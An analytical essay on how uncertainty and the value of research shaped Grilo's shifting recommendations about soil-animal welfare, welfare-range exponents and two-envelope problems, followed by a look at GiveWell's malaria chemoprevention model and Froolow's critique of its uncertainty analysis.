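| 3 June 2025 | Fund health charities that expand farmland. Eating less meat is probably harmful. Research on the sign is "very worth it". | First estimate for nematodes, mites and springtails |
| 26 October 2025 | Research on the sign first, then health charities, then eating more beef | A comparison of eleven foods, with research now ahead of both kinds of action |
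| 15 November 2025 | Only research on soil animals | Doubt about whether farmland holds fewer nematodes |
| Later comment on the November post | Research on comparing welfare across species, and with digital systems | He decided that he had understated how uncertain such comparisons are |
| Spring 2026 | Research on soil animals and on comparing species, with no change in land use | His estimates of the size of the effects now ranged from negligible to overwhelming |

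The October advice on food followed from the model. Producing a kilogram of beef takes 326 square metres of land for a year, which removes 1.39 billion years of soil animal life, summed across all the animals. It adds about 3 days of life for a cow. Grilo never thought beef was the best way to expand farmland. In August 2025, in *Saving human lives cheaply is the most cost-effective way of increasing animal welfare?*, he compared beef with chicken campaigns, health charities and a project to stun shrimp before slaughter. He estimated that buying beef was about 4% as cost-effective as the High Impact Philanthropy Fund, which pays for health policy work such as campaigns for taxes on sugary drinks.

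Grilo wrote at one point that he could no longer tell whether even that fund did good or harm. People who live longer need more farmland, but people who eat less sugar and salt may eat less food altogether. He later calculated that the fund expanded farmland about 79% as much as he had thought, and kept recommending it.

### Does farmland hold fewer nematodes?

The change in November came from the assumption about nematode densities. Grilo looked at analyses by Pothula and colleagues (2019) and Li and colleagues (2022), and neither made it clear whether farmland holds more or fewer nematodes than the land it replaces. In some comparisons, cropland had more than wild land recovering from earlier use. A reader then pointed out that in the models of Li and colleagues, about half of the variation came from differences between the research groups that supplied the data, and only 17% from land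 use and the environment.

Some evidence still favours his first assumption. Ashworth's *Underground wildlife is slow to recover from soil damage* describes a study that found much smaller populations of soil species in croplands and plantations than elsewhere. But that result is for soil life in general and may not hold for nematodes, because some feed on crops and others breed quickly in disturbed ground.

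This doubt weakens the ranking more than it first appears to, because the effect of farmland on nematodes is now the product of two uncertain numbers, the change in their population and the quality of their lives, as in the earlier A × B example. Suppose farmland either removes or adds one unit of nematodes. The table gives the value of learning each answer, using Grilo's average and spread for $q$.

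| Probability that farmland reduces nematodes | Value of learning whether their lives are good | Value of learning what farmland does to their numbers | Value of learning both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.91 | 0 | 0.91 |
| 75% | 0.45 | 0.17 | 1.07 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.34 | 1.24 |

Grilo's position in June was in effect that of the first row, where quality of life is the only question worth asking. If the odds on farmland are even, learning that nematodes suffer would not help anyone decide whether to expand or reduce it. The order of the two questions reverses when the probability in the first column falls to about 63%. Learning both is worth more than before on every row below the first, so Grilo was right to keep recommending research. A study of nematode suffering alone, funded in June, might have been of no use until a second study came in.

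The June model also left out a third question, whether life in farmed soil is better or worse than life in wild soil. In a later post, Grilo wrote the change in total welfare as

$$\Delta W = P\,\Delta w + \Delta P\,w + \Delta P\,\Delta w$$

where $P$ is the population before the change, $w$ is the average welfare of each animal before the change, and $\Delta P$ and $\Delta w$ are the changes in the two. The June model had only the middle term, because it gave every nematode the same welfare wherever it lived.

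The missing terms can cancel the result. In the grassland example, the supposed gain disappears if the 1.24 million remaining nematodes have a $q$ of −1.58 instead of −0.67. This difference of 0.91 is well within the spread of 3.04 that Grilo gave to $q$ itself. Ploughing, pesticides and fertiliser could plausibly make the difference larger or smaller, or reverse it.

Grilo concluded that one can be sure of an improvement only if, for each group of animals, living conditions improve, the population grows, and welfare was positive to begin with. He considered three groups (ants and termites, mites and springtails, and nematodes) and thought that expanding farmland did not reliably meet any of the nine resulting conditions. Together, the conditions are sufficient but not necessary for an improvement, because a large gain for one group can outweigh a loss for another. If they are not met, the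 overall effect could still be positive or negative.

### Learning, or an unstable ranking?

One could read this history as the method working as it should, and as a reason to trust it more than a model whose author never withdrew anything. Grilo published his inputs, readers found the weak ones, and within months he changed his advice and explained why. His general conclusion, that learning more is worth more than acting now, became stronger as the doubts accumulated.

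But funders have to choose specific questions, and the question at the top of his list changed twice. It was first whether soil animals have good lives, then how their welfare varies with land use, then how to compare their welfare with that of other species. When he ranked each question first, his model either left out the next one or gave it too narrow a range, as if it were nearly settled.

Grilo's uncertainty about farming grew at nearly every step. Someone whose probabilities fit her evidence should expect new evidence to narrow her uncertainty on average, because the variance she expects to have left after learning something cannot exceed the variance she started with. One increase is normal, but a series of them suggests that the original ranges were too narrow. Both analyses of nematodes had appeared before his June estimate, so a few days of reading would have changed the ranking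 and cost far less than any of the recommended studies.

The claim that effects on soil animals are much larger than effects on the intended beneficiaries is also unstable, though it was supposed to make the sign irrelevant. For GiveWell's top charities, Grilo estimated in June 2025 that the effect on soil animals was 90,000 times the effect on people. In November he put it at 610,000 times, after adding ants and termites and changing how he scaled welfare by neurons. By spring 2026, after another change to the scaling, his best estimate was 41.5 times, and the range he considered reasonable ran from about a hundred-thousandth to 10.9 billion times.

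The premise still holds if the ratio is 41.5, but if it is a hundred-thousandth, soil animals have no bearing on whether to fund a health charity, and that reason for studying them disappears. If we average over the range, the high end decides the result, as with the uncertain scale in the invented example. The advice to ignore the signs therefore replaces one unknown with another that may be harder to estimate.

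### What readers objected

Several readers thought that odds this close to even could not support any advice. One called 55% "way too close to a 50% chance". Crisford saw the sensitivity itself as a reason to reject the method, since each new piece of information could switch its user from wanting to destroy nature to wanting to destroy humanity. Grilo replied that the practical choice was between slightly more and slightly less farmland, rather than between those two, and that it is not absurd for this choice to depend on an uncertain fact.

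He also gave an example to show that uncertain effects cannot simply be dropped. In it, an intervention is certain to help farmed animals by 1 QALY. It also has a 30% chance of harming soil animals by 1,000 QALYs, a 20% chance of helping them by 1,000, and otherwise almost no effect on them. Its expected effect is a net loss of 99 QALYs.

The arithmetic is correct, but the answer comes entirely from the gap between 30% and 20%. Each percentage point of that gap is worth 10 QALYs, so a gap of a tenth of a point, say 25.05% against 24.95%, would cancel the certain benefit. No one can judge the life of a mite that finely. The example shows that the uncertain effects matter and that the person using the numbers cannot tell whether they are good or bad, so it supports his case for research much better than his case for beef.

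A related complaint was that Grilo's advice accepts a certain harm for a speculative benefit. Producing more beef means farming more cattle, and one reader compared this to pushing a man off a bridge to stop a train when there is probably nobody on the tracks. Grilo replied that some ways of expanding farmland also help farmed animals, such as the campaigns for slower-growing chickens, and that he guessed cattle raised on pasture had good lives. Another reader noted that if the estimates are even roughly right, people who campaign against beef may also be causing a great deal of suffering, and have no better basis for their confidence about whether the overall effect is good or bad.

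Others objected that constantly changing advice is impractical. One reader, Nick, said a community cannot go from campaigning against meat to campaigning for huge farms on the strength of an extremely uncertain calculation. Grilo agreed that switching over small differences is wasteful. Someone who gives up a year of work to move to a career that is 0.1% more useful would need a thousand years to make up for it. When it is unclear whether an action does good or harm, he said, switching back and forth achieves nothing, but it is unclear whether that is worse than steadily backing something harmful. In those cases he would put resources into reducing the uncertainty.

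This is probably his best reply, and it counts against the order in which he gave his advice. If one expects to learn soon that a recommendation was wrong, and changing course is expensive, one has good reason to wait before issuing it. In October he was still recommending both beef and the research that might have shown beef to be harmful, and he withdrew the beef recommendation about three weeks later.

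Some critics doubted that anyone could check the inputs. A reader who writes about randomized trials said the analyses hinge on assumptions he had "no idea how to verify even in theory", and wondered whether it would take him hundreds of hours to form any view about nematodes. In December 2025, Grilo posted a question on the forum, *What would you do to increase the welfare of sentient soil animals*, in which readers had to imagine a world where only soil animals and microbes could feel anything. Henry Howard replied that whether soil microbes are sentient, and whether their lives are good, seemed "completely unanswerable", even with a billion dollars. Grilo suggested that Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that has estimated welfare ranges for larger animals, could extend its work to soil animals. Elsewhere he has said that hardly anyone has tried, so nobody can be confident that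 it is hopeless.

In the model, a study that removed a quarter of the variance in the nematode $q$ would be worth about 0.33 per unit, compared with 0.91 for complete knowledge. One that removed a tenth would be worth 0.14, and one that removed a hundredth only 0.0015. The value falls this steeply because a weak study can rarely move the average from −0.67 to above zero. Howard's doubt is therefore more damaging than doubt about the sign, because the high value of complete knowledge is nearly irrelevant if researchers can learn only a little about how nematodes feel.

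Michael St. Jules, another forum reader, argued that a judgement this speculative should be given as a range, such as 40% to 70%, instead of 55%. Grilo asked why 55% was too low to act on if 70% would be high enough. St. Jules answered that he had no threshold in mind. His concern was that a reasonable range included values above and below 50%, so that more soil animals and fewer soil animals could each look bad. Someone who dislikes the risk of making things worse might then avoid interventions that greatly change wild populations, or combine ones that push in opposite directions. Under another approach to ranges, one could ignore the soil animals altogether.

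Using a range for the odds weakens the research recommendation less than it weakens the advice on land. With the spread at Grilo's figure, going from 40% to 70% changes the best choice from leaving the land alone to farming it, but the value of knowing $q$ stays between 0.58 and 1.21, with its peak at 50%. That factor of two is small compared with the effect of the spread. In the earlier table, changing the spread from 10 to 1 changed the value by a factor of fifty. So if one accepts St. Jules's point, it would make sense to apply it to the spread as well, for which Grilo used a single value that most readers did not question.

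St. Jules also thought the exercise useful. People in the field mostly ignore indirect effects on wild animals by default, and he saw no good justification for that. Grilo's calculation on shrimp supports this view. Stunning shrimp before slaughter looks like one of the safest ways to reduce suffering, but it may raise the price of shrimp a little and lead some people to eat farmed fish instead. On Grilo's November figures, if fish replaced more than 0.0374% of the shrimp affected, the change in the welfare of soil animals would exceed the benefit to the shrimp. When a reader argued that Grilo was too sure about comparisons between species, Grilo accepted that the threshold could be a hundred times higher, and later that he had underestimated this uncertainty in general.

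### What research has followed

Very little money has gone to the questions Grilo raised. In June 2026, Wild Animal Initiative, a charity that funds research on wild animal welfare, chose 13 projects from 400 expressions of interest and gave them $727,658 in total (*13 new research grants awarded*, 2026). None is about nematodes, mites or springtails. The closest is a $10,000 project on Florida harvester ants, in which researchers will move whole colonies into replica nests made of ice and observe their behaviour afterwards. Another grant, of $92,148, funds work on signs of good and bad welfare in cockroaches, crickets and carrion beetles.

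When Grilo checked in November 2025, the same charity had spent a total of $460,000 on invertebrates. He searched its grantees and found nothing on any of the main soil groups. The Shrimp Welfare Project alone received $2.9 million in 2024. Grilo knew of two unpublished proposals on soil animals and expected one to start in 2026.

Other funders have said they are willing to support research on soil animals. The Animal Welfare Fund invited applications on their sentience and living conditions. Bob Fischer and Mal Graham, who make most of the decisions at the Arthropoda Foundation, said they would fund a round of grants on the subject if donors paid for it, because most of the foundation's money is reserved for farmed insects and shrimp. Fischer, speaking for himself, thought $50,000 would be enough for a round on ants or termites. Unlike Grilo, Fischer and Graham reject single precise probabilities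 and look for grants that could lead to actions that seem good under many different probabilities.

The insect project comes closest to testing whether such research can succeed. The researchers will measure stress markers, fat reserves and movement, then check these against a test of whether the animals respond to ambiguous signals as though expecting something bad. If this works, they will be able to tell whether one group of beetles is worse off than another, but not, from these measures alone, whether either group's lives are worth living, because that requires a zero point on the scale. For Grilo's problem, researchers could estimate $\Delta w$, which his first model left out, by comparing insects in farmed and wild soil. Finding the sign of $w$, which he originally called crucial, would require a different kind of evidence.

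## How much a nematode or a microbe counts

Whether nematodes suffer matters to a health charity only if a nematode's suffering has some weight compared with a year of human life. The welfare range $R$ represents that weight in Grilo's formula, so the argument that the stakes are large depends on a number nobody has measured.

### How Rethink Priorities builds a welfare range

The most widely used figures come from Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates* (2023), which covers eleven farmed species. The project assumes that welfare consists only of pleasant and unpleasant experiences, and that equal amounts of welfare count equally whoever has them. An animal's welfare range then depends on how intense its best and worst experiences can be.

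Nobody can measure that intensity directly, so the researchers looked for indirect signs. They started from theories of what pleasure and pain are for, such as helping an animal learn or choose between options. They listed over 100 traits that might go with more intense feelings, such as reversal learning, the ability to stop a rewarded behaviour and switch to another. They searched the scientific literature for each trait in each species, fed the results into several models, and ran simulations to get a distribution for each species. They also made a partial adjustment for how fast each animal may experience time. Finally, they adjusted for the probability that the species is sentient at all.

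On a scale where a human is 1, Rethink Priorities' median estimates are 0.515 for pigs, 0.332 for chickens, 0.031 for shrimp and 0.002 for silkworms. These figures compare the intensity of experiences at a given moment and ignore lifespan, so a chicken's 0.332 does not mean that three chickens are worth one person. The estimates are very uncertain, with a 90% range for shrimp of 0 to 1.149. Rethink Priorities calls them placeholders and says it has no independent way to check their accuracy.

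A book followed in 2024, edited by Bob Fischer, who led the project. In *New Open Access Book*, Fischer says that the basic method is the same and that the book is not the last word. The book's estimates combine a model that counts traits (weighted 60%), one that uses features of the nervous system (30%), and one that gives every sentient animal the same range as a human (10%). Grilo complained that the book justifies these weights in about one line. The weights matter a lot for simple animals, because the third model alone gives any sentient creature a range of at least 0.1 before the adjustment for sentience.

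Neither version includes nematodes.

### The neuron-count rule

To get a figure for nematodes, Grilo replaced the list of traits with a formula:

$$R = \left(\frac{n}{86\text{ billion}}\right)^k$$

Here $n$ is the animal's number of neurons, 86 billion is the number in a human, and $k$ is an exponent that sets how quickly the welfare range shrinks as brains get smaller. Every animal has a human's welfare range if $k$ is 0, while an animal with half as many neurons as a human has half the range if $k$ is 1. Grilo fitted the formula to the book's estimates and found that an exponent of 0.188 explained 78.6% of their variance. But he preferred 0.5 in August 2025 and 1 by spring 2026. Neither of those values comes from a fit, and 0.188 was fitted only to other estimates.

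He gave the typical soil nematode 240 neurons, which is 2.79 billionths of the human number. He then raised that fraction to a power to calculate how much the nematode counts.

| Exponent | Chicken | Shrimp | Nematode | Nematodes needed to match one human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.188 | 0.33 | 0.074 | 0.025 | 41 |
| 0.5 | 0.051 | 0.001 | 0.000053 | 18,900 |
| 1 | 0.0026 | 1 millionth | 2.8 billionths | 358 million |
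| 2 | 6.6 millionths | 1 trillionth | 7.8 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 128 quadrillion |

The exact neuron count hardly matters compared with the exponent. The laboratory worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons as an adult, and using that figure instead of 240 would raise the nematode's value by a quarter at most for exponents up to 1. Raising the exponent from 0.5 to 1 divides that value by 19,000.

### How the soil effects change with the exponent

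In August 2025, Grilo was confident that the exponent affected the ratio of soil effects to intended effects "by far" more than any other input. He also thought that soil effects dominate for exponents up to 1, the only ones he then considered plausible. He repeated both claims for food in *More animal farming increases animal welfare if soil animals have negative lives?*, where shrimp had the lowest ratio and milk the highest. The table uses his August and October figures to give the effect on soil animals as a multiple of the effect on the people or farmed animals directly affected.

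| Action | Exponent 0.19 | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigns for cage-free eggs | 77,800 | 1,150 | 1.48 |
| Campaigns for slower-growing meat chickens | 1.22 million | 18,000 | 23.3 |
| GiveWell's top charities | 263 million | 610,000 | 41.5 |
| Producing shrimp | 1,330 | 223 | 14.8 |
| Producing milk | 1.76 billion | 11.6 million | 4,010 |

The claim holds everywhere in the table, but only just in the first row. At an exponent of 1, if the effect of cage-free campaigns on farmland were a third smaller than Grilo estimated, their effect on chickens would exceed it. On his figures, the two effects are equal at an exponent of about 1.03, and for GiveWell's top charities they are equal at about 1.2. By spring 2026 he accepted exponents up to 2 as reasonable, so the claim no longer holds for every exponent he accepts. An exponent of 2 gives the low end of his range for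 GiveWell's charities, a hundred-thousandth.

### Objections to the rule

Rethink Priorities had already advised in 2022 against relying on neuron counts alone. The group accepts that an animal needs some minimum number of neurons to feel pain, but found no good evidence that having more neurons beyond that makes feelings stronger. Some brain-imaging studies link greater pain to more volume in the relevant brain regions, and others link it to less. Bees have few neurons but can play, and can recognise by one sense an object they learned by another. Intelligence may even dull suffering, since a person in pain can tell herself that it will soon be over. The group still treats neuron counts as one measure among several. Grilo agreed that other factors matter, but preferred a simple formula because it reduces noise and extends easily to animals nobody has assessed.

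That ease of extension is also a weakness. By Grilo's count, the animal in the book with the fewest neurons is a shrimp, with about 86,000. A nematode has about 1/360 as many, so its value comes from extending the line well past the last data point. Fischer told Grilo that the method was never meant for animals so unlikely to be sentient, though he admitted that there is no precise cutoff. He suspects that at some point the probability of sentience "falls off a cliff". If so, a smooth curve will overstate the value of everything below that point.

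Grilo replied that valuing an animal at exactly zero means ignoring any number of them. He also tested giving zero value to every animal with fewer neurons than a shrimp, which removes nematodes, mites and springtails but leaves ants and termites. At an exponent of 0.19, the soil effects of GiveWell's top charities are still 83,600 times the benefit to people. For cage-free campaigns, the soil effect is now about 20 times the benefit to chickens and has the opposite sign, because on his figures the extra farmland holds more termites. So the cutoff can change whether the campaign looks good or bad, as well as how much is at stake.

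Another objection is that small probabilities multiplied by huge populations dominate the result. In *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, the probability that *C. elegans* is sentient has a mean of 6.8% but a median of only 0.4%. Laura Duffy, who worked on the estimate, explained that the mean was high largely because she had read one expert's phrase "probably not sentient" as 10–35%, which she called an off-the-cuff judgement. The other people whose views informed the estimate gave less than 2%. Duffy now thinks the mean should be lower, and she rejects any decision method in which tiny chances of enormous stakes dominate.

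Grilo thought 6.8% was, if anything, too low. He cited the philosopher Kristin Andrews, who notes that these worms have short-term and long-term memory and that morphine changes how quickly they respond to heat. He added that a chance of several percent is too large to ignore, since people wear seat belts to guard against a risk of death of a few billionths per kilometre.

This is a fair answer about sentience, but the same problem is worse for the exponent. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the exponent is 1 and gives a 1% chance to 0.188. The expected welfare range of a nematode is then about 0.00025, which is 88,000 times its value at an exponent of 1. Nearly all of it comes from the 1%, so the view they are 99% sure of has almost no influence on the result. The invented charity had the same difficulty when it did not know the scale of its side effects.

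Some readers objected to adding up mild suffering in this way. Wladimir Alonso of the Welfare Footprint Institute, which measures how long animals spend in different degrees of pain, told Grilo that ants and nematodes probably cannot suffer intensely. He saw no sound basis for saying how much mild discomfort equals an hour of agony. Grilo answered that he cares about total expected welfare, so a billion years of suffering at a billionth of the intensity matters as much as one year at full intensity. On Alonso's view, soil animals may drop out of the ranking whatever the exponent.

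### Bacteria, archaea and trees

The soil also contains about 3 × 10²⁹ bacteria and archaea (single-celled organisms that resemble bacteria), roughly 600 million for every nematode. They have no neurons, so the neuron-count rule gives them a value of zero. Grilo thought this too low because he was not certain that neurons are necessary for welfare.

Grilo first tried to include microbes in summer 2025, with a method that borrowed from an early version of Rethink Priorities' method. He assumed that a bacterium's probability of sentience is to a nematode's as a nematode's is to a human's, which gave 6.8% of 6.8%, or 0.46%. On that estimate, bacteria together had almost 5 quadrillion times the potential for welfare of all humans. Fischer replied that the method could not support conclusions about microbes. Grilo thought the values were much too high and took them as a reason to distrust Rethink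 Priorities' original ranges, but he still expected effects on microbes to exceed those on soil animals.

Around the turn of 2026, Grilo tried a rule that replaced the number of neurons with an organism's resting energy use, which he put at 82.8 watts for a human and about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ watts for a bacterium. He argued that producing welfare takes energy. A reader suggested that energy use may go with welfare only because animals with more neurons use more energy, in which case the rule would give no information about organisms without neurons. Grilo conceded that this could well be right.

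The next table gives each group's total welfare as a multiple of the human total. The negative signs reflect his guess that these creatures' lives are slightly bad, and the positive sign for trees is also a guess.

| Group | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 1 | Exponent 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soil bacteria and archaea | −64.2 billion | −389 | −0.000002 |
| Soil nematodes | −77,800 | −0.35 | −0.000002 |
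| Trees | 110 | 34 | 10.6 |

Grilo considered all three exponents reasonable. Bacteria have the largest total at exponents of 0.5 and 1. At 1.5, trees have the largest total, and bacteria and nematodes hardly count.

### Why the ranking moves towards smaller beings

This drift follows from the arithmetic. Suppose a group has $N$ members that each use energy $m$, so that the group as a whole uses $T = Nm$. Its total welfare, apart from how good or bad the lives are, is proportional to

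$$N m^k = T\, m^{k-1}$$

If two groups use the same total energy, any exponent below 1 gives more weight to the group with the smaller members, and any exponent above 1 does the reverse. At an exponent of 0.5, a group whose members are a million times smaller counts for a thousand times as much.

On Grilo's figures, cattle, wild mammals, wild fish and each of the five groups of soil animals use between 0.55 and 3 times as much energy in total as humans do, but their populations differ by a factor of hundreds of billions. The exponent therefore largely determines the order of these groups, and whether small creatures rank highest depends mainly on whether the analyst chose an exponent below 1. Bacteria have a further advantage because they use about 1,400 times as much energy in total as humans, but even that disappears if the exponent is much above 1.

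Where the series ends also depends on the proxy. Counting neurons leaves out bacteria, and measuring energy use leaves out viruses, which use none outside a cell. Grilo moved from nematodes to bacteria because he changed the proxy, without any new evidence that bacteria feel anything. So the model's ranking of the beings is mostly an artefact of the proxy.

This still affects the research Grilo had recommended. If effects on microbes are much larger than effects on nematodes, and nobody knows whether microbes have good lives, then learning that nematodes suffer would not tell anyone whether to expand farmland. Grilo had used the same argument to set aside farmed animals. He accepted it here too and became more pessimistic about research on how to help soil animals, saying he would not know whether helping them did good or harm overall.

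### Does the choice of unit matter?

The top question on his list is now how to compare welfare across species. Unlike the earlier ones, it matters even to people who care nothing about soil animals. Grilo estimated that stunning shrimp before slaughter yields 20.6 years of healthy human life per dollar at an exponent of 0.5, and the same rule gives 0.0206 at an exponent of 1. The High Impact Philanthropy Fund yields 0.148 at either exponent because it helps people. So the better choice depends on the exponent, even with soil animals left out.

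But the value of learning the exponent is hard to estimate. Suppose exponents of 0.5 and 1 are equally likely. We can measure the benefits in years of healthy human life or healthy shrimp life, and both units are consistent with the rule.

| Benefit per dollar | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stunning shrimp, in human years | 20.6 | 0.0206 | 10.3 |
| Health fund, in human years | 0.148 | 0.148 | 0.148 |
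| Stunning shrimp, in shrimp years | 20,600 | 20,600 | 20,600 |
| Health fund, in shrimp years | 148 | 148,000 | 74,100 |

On average, stunning shrimp is about 70 times better than the health fund when measured in human years, but the health fund is 3.6 times better when measured in shrimp years. The facts and probabilities are the same in both cases. Philosophers call this the two envelopes problem. It happens because averaging gives extra weight to whichever possibility makes the numbers large, and which possibility that is depends on the unit.

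The value of research also changes with the unit. In human years, learning the exponent is worth about 0.06, or 0.6% of what the better option already offers. In shrimp years, it is worth about 10,200, or 14%. A funder could reasonably ignore the question in the first case and pay for a study in the second. One argument for human years is that people know their own pains at first hand, while the shrimp's are in doubt. If we accept that argument, learning the exponent is worth little compared with the stakes, and Grilo's reason for putting the question first is weaker than it looks.

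His own argument for the research is that the possible errors are large. Ambitious Impact, which helps start new charities, gives shrimp a welfare range of 19.9% of a human's, while his energy rule with an exponent of 1 gives about 5 millionths. If the second figure is nearer the truth, he argues, funders should cut spending on shrimp by more than 90%. He committed $2,000 for Rethink Priorities to work out which projects would reduce the uncertainty most cheaply. In January 2026 the organisation had no work scheduled on the subject, and Fischer has said that a lack of funding is holding it back.

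More money would improve the data on traits. For example, Rethink Priorities says its estimate for shrimp could change significantly if reversal learning were found to have ten levels and shrimp reached only the second. It is less clear that such data could settle the exponent. Browning (2023), in *Welfare comparisons within and across species*, argues that comparisons between animals are underdetermined, meaning that the same measurements support more than one conclusion. If a shrimp reacts less than a chicken to an injury, it may feel less pain, or it may feel as much and show it less, and recording only the reaction cannot distinguish these possibilities.

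## GiveWell's models of health charities

Grilo had to guess almost every number that mattered in his estimates. GiveWell has better evidence, because it mostly recommends health programmes that researchers have tested in randomized trials. Hardly anyone doubts, for example, that the direct effect of a medicine that prevents malaria is good for children. How much good each programme does per dollar remains uncertain. Ranking the uncertainties is therefore an easier task here, since the ranking is only needed to refine a choice among programmes that probably all help.

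### From a trial to a cost-effectiveness figure

One of these programmes gives young children monthly courses of antimalarial medicine during the season when most malaria occurs. GiveWell's *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* (2024) works through the calculation for Burkina Faso, where the charity Malaria Consortium supports the campaigns.

Protecting one child for a year costs $5.69, so $1 million reaches about 176,000 children. Without the medicine, 0.67% of them would die each year from malaria or from illnesses that malaria makes worse. About 70% of those deaths fall in the malaria season, and the medicine prevents 79% of the ones that do. The number of deaths averted is therefore

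$$176{,}000 \times 0.0067 \times 0.70 \times 0.79 \approx 650$$

or one for about every $1,500.

To compare this with other programmes, GiveWell converts benefits into units of value. One unit is the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year, and averting the death of a child under five counts as 116 units. The programme produces about 0.075 units per dollar from averting these deaths alone. Giving the dollar to a poor household as cash produces about 0.0033 units, so the programme is about 23 times as cost-effective as cash, which GiveWell writes as 23x. GiveWell then makes several adjustments. It publishes the first and last totals, and the others come from applying its percentages in turn.

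| Step | Adjustment | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths of young children averted | | 23x |
| Higher income in later life, fewer deaths among older people | these make up 20% of the main benefits | 28x |
| Other benefits and downsides | +19% | 34x |
| Doubts about the charity's delivery | −8% | 31x |
| Other funders who would have paid instead | −43% | 18x |

Only one of these numbers comes from the trials. A combined analysis found that the medicine cuts malaria cases by 75%. GiveWell adjusts this slightly to 79% and assumes that deaths fall in the same proportion. The death rate comes from a statistical model of global disease, because records of causes of death are poor in the countries concerned. GiveWell then adds 0.75 indirect deaths for each death from malaria itself. The last adjustment rests on a judgement about what other funders would have done.

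### Which inputs matter most

For each main input, GiveWell's staff give a range from the 25th to the 75th percentile, which they think is as likely as not to contain the true value. They then recalculate the result at each end of the range, keeping the other inputs at their best guesses.

| Input | Best guess | 25th to 75th percentile | Resulting cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly death rate without the medicine | 0.67% | 0.31% to 0.95% | 8x to 25x |
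| Adjustment for other funders | −43% | −64% to −23% | 11x to 24x |
| Reduction in deaths from the medicine | 79% | 67% to 85% | 15x to 19x |
| Share of deaths in the malaria season | 70% | 62% to 79% | 16x to 20x |
| Cost per child | $5.69 | $5.30 to $6.50 | 16x to 19x |

The trials did not measure the top two inputs. In *Malaria Consortium — SMC Expansion in Chad (June 2025)* (2025), GiveWell named the first as a main reservation, with unusually low confidence in the figures for child deaths from malaria. The ranking of inputs has also changed over time. In an earlier sensitivity analysis, GiveWell found its malaria models particularly sensitive to malaria's long-term effect on income, which now moves the Burkina Faso result only between 17x and 19x.

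The third row may belong higher in the table. A large observational study of real campaigns found that they cut malaria cases by only about 25% to 55%, which is entirely outside GiveWell's range for the medicine. If the true reduction were 25%, the programme would come out at about 6x. GiveWell considers the trials more reliable, but a range that gave the observational study more weight would put this input level with the top two.

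Changing one input at a time also understates how low the result could go. Setting either the death rate or the adjustment for other funders to its 25th percentile leaves the total at 8x or higher, but setting both there lowers it to about 5x.

### Giving every input the same range

To keep personal opinion out of the ranking, an analyst can give every input the same relative range. With GiveWell's 2019 models of eight charities, the analyst could let each input vary by 20% either side of its best guess and run the models on many random combinations. The analyst could then measure how far the whole distribution of results shifts, on average, once one input is known.

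On these terms, the figure for vitamin A supplements depends most on a factual question, how much the supplements reduce child deaths. For the malaria medicine, the top inputs are the correction for weaknesses in the trials and the share of malaria deaths that fall in the malaria season. The value placed on a child's life also matters, but less. The figure for bednets depends on practical matters, such as the price of a net and how many each person gets, and on how many deaths the nets prevent. Cash transfers are the only case where a value judgement, the worth of extra consumption to a poor person, is among the few leading inputs. For the four deworming charities, no input is clearly the most important.

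The list changes if the question is which inputs would reorder the charities. Inputs that many of the models share, such as the value of extra income, then matter less because they move several charities in the same direction, while inputs specific to one charity matter more. Three ways of measuring a change in the order also give different lists. Any two of them put 36% to 43% of all pairs of inputs in opposite orders, compared with 50% for two random lists. Some of this difference is probably noise from the simulation.

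Giving every input an equal range is still arbitrary. The price of a bednet is less uncertain than the effect of childhood deworming on adult income, so the ranking reflects how the equations are built and gives a funder little guidance on where research would help.

### Froolow's critique

Froolow, who models cost-effectiveness for a large pharmaceutical company, rebuilt GiveWell's model and applied the standard tools of health economics to it in *Methods for improving uncertainty analysis in EA cost-effectiveness models* (2022). Froolow complained that GiveWell and similar organisations discussed their uncertainty at length but seldom calculated whether it could change a decision.

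The simplest remedy is threshold analysis, which finds the value of an input at which the best choice changes. Preventing malaria also prevents some deaths from other causes, which GiveWell had mistakenly left out of its model of the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes bednets. Froolow found that the foundation would overtake Sightsavers, then the top charity in the rebuilt model, only if each malaria death averted also averted at least 1.44 deaths from other causes. GiveWell estimated from the research that the ratio was between 0.5 and 1.0. That whole range is below 1.44, so the mistake did not affect which charity came first, whatever the exact ratio.

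Froolow then varied the model's inputs one by one, 124 of them by one count, and kept only the changes that moved Sightsavers out of first place. At least ten did, and Helen Keller International, which provides vitamin A, mostly replaced it. The most influential inputs were largely value judgements: how much to discount future benefits, how to weigh income against health, and how fast the value of money falls as people get richer.

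This looks like the opposite of the result from equal ranges, but much of the difference probably comes from the ranges. Varying a 4% discount rate by 20% either way gives a range of 3.2% to 4.8%, while Froolow let it run from 0% to 6%. Froolow set the ranges at 5%, 20% or 50% by gut feeling about each input, and warned that nobody could use the rankings as a guide until GiveWell had put in its own ranges.

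The estimates of what research is worth are just as sensitive. GiveWell had marked down Helen Keller International's results to 66% for the risk of waste and errors, and the charity would become the best choice if the right figure were above 92%. Froolow first assumed that every value between 32% and 100% was equally likely, which gives a 12% chance of being above 92%. Finding out the right figure would then be worth about $4 million, assuming GiveWell would move all its money to the best charity for 40 years. When Froolow changed the shape of the distribution, the question dropped off a list whose last entry was worth $3 million.

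Two studies came first on that list, at $10 million each. One would examine how the causes of child death had changed since the vitamin A trials, and the other how the value of extra income falls as people get richer. Repeating the main deworming trial came lower, at $5 million. Froolow divided all these figures by ten to allow for GiveWell spreading its money among charities. This keeps the order the same but shows how rough the amounts are.

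The last tool is simulation, which varies all the inputs at once. In 500 runs, Sightsavers and Helen Keller International were each the best charity about a third of the time. Sightsavers was the most cost-effective when every input was set to its best guess, but Helen Keller International and the Against Malaria Foundation had higher average cost-effectiveness across the runs. Froolow thought this was because the range for the discount rate was lopsided, running four points below the best guess and only two above.

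In some runs, deworming did harm, the only case where the sign of a direct effect was in doubt. Most of these runs had drawn an impossible value for an input in the income formula, a value that Froolow admitted should have been excluded. In others, a donation drove away more money from other funders than it added. The doubt about the sign therefore came mainly from a careless input range and gives no information about deworming itself.

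Some of Froolow's results are more useful because they do not depend on exact inputs. Sightsavers and Helen Keller International swap places in the ranking when a year of life is worth about as much as doubling 3.5 people's income for a year. A donor only needs to judge whether a year of life is worth more or less than that. No trial could settle that question, but the calculation makes it much easier to think about.

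### GiveWell's reply and its present practice

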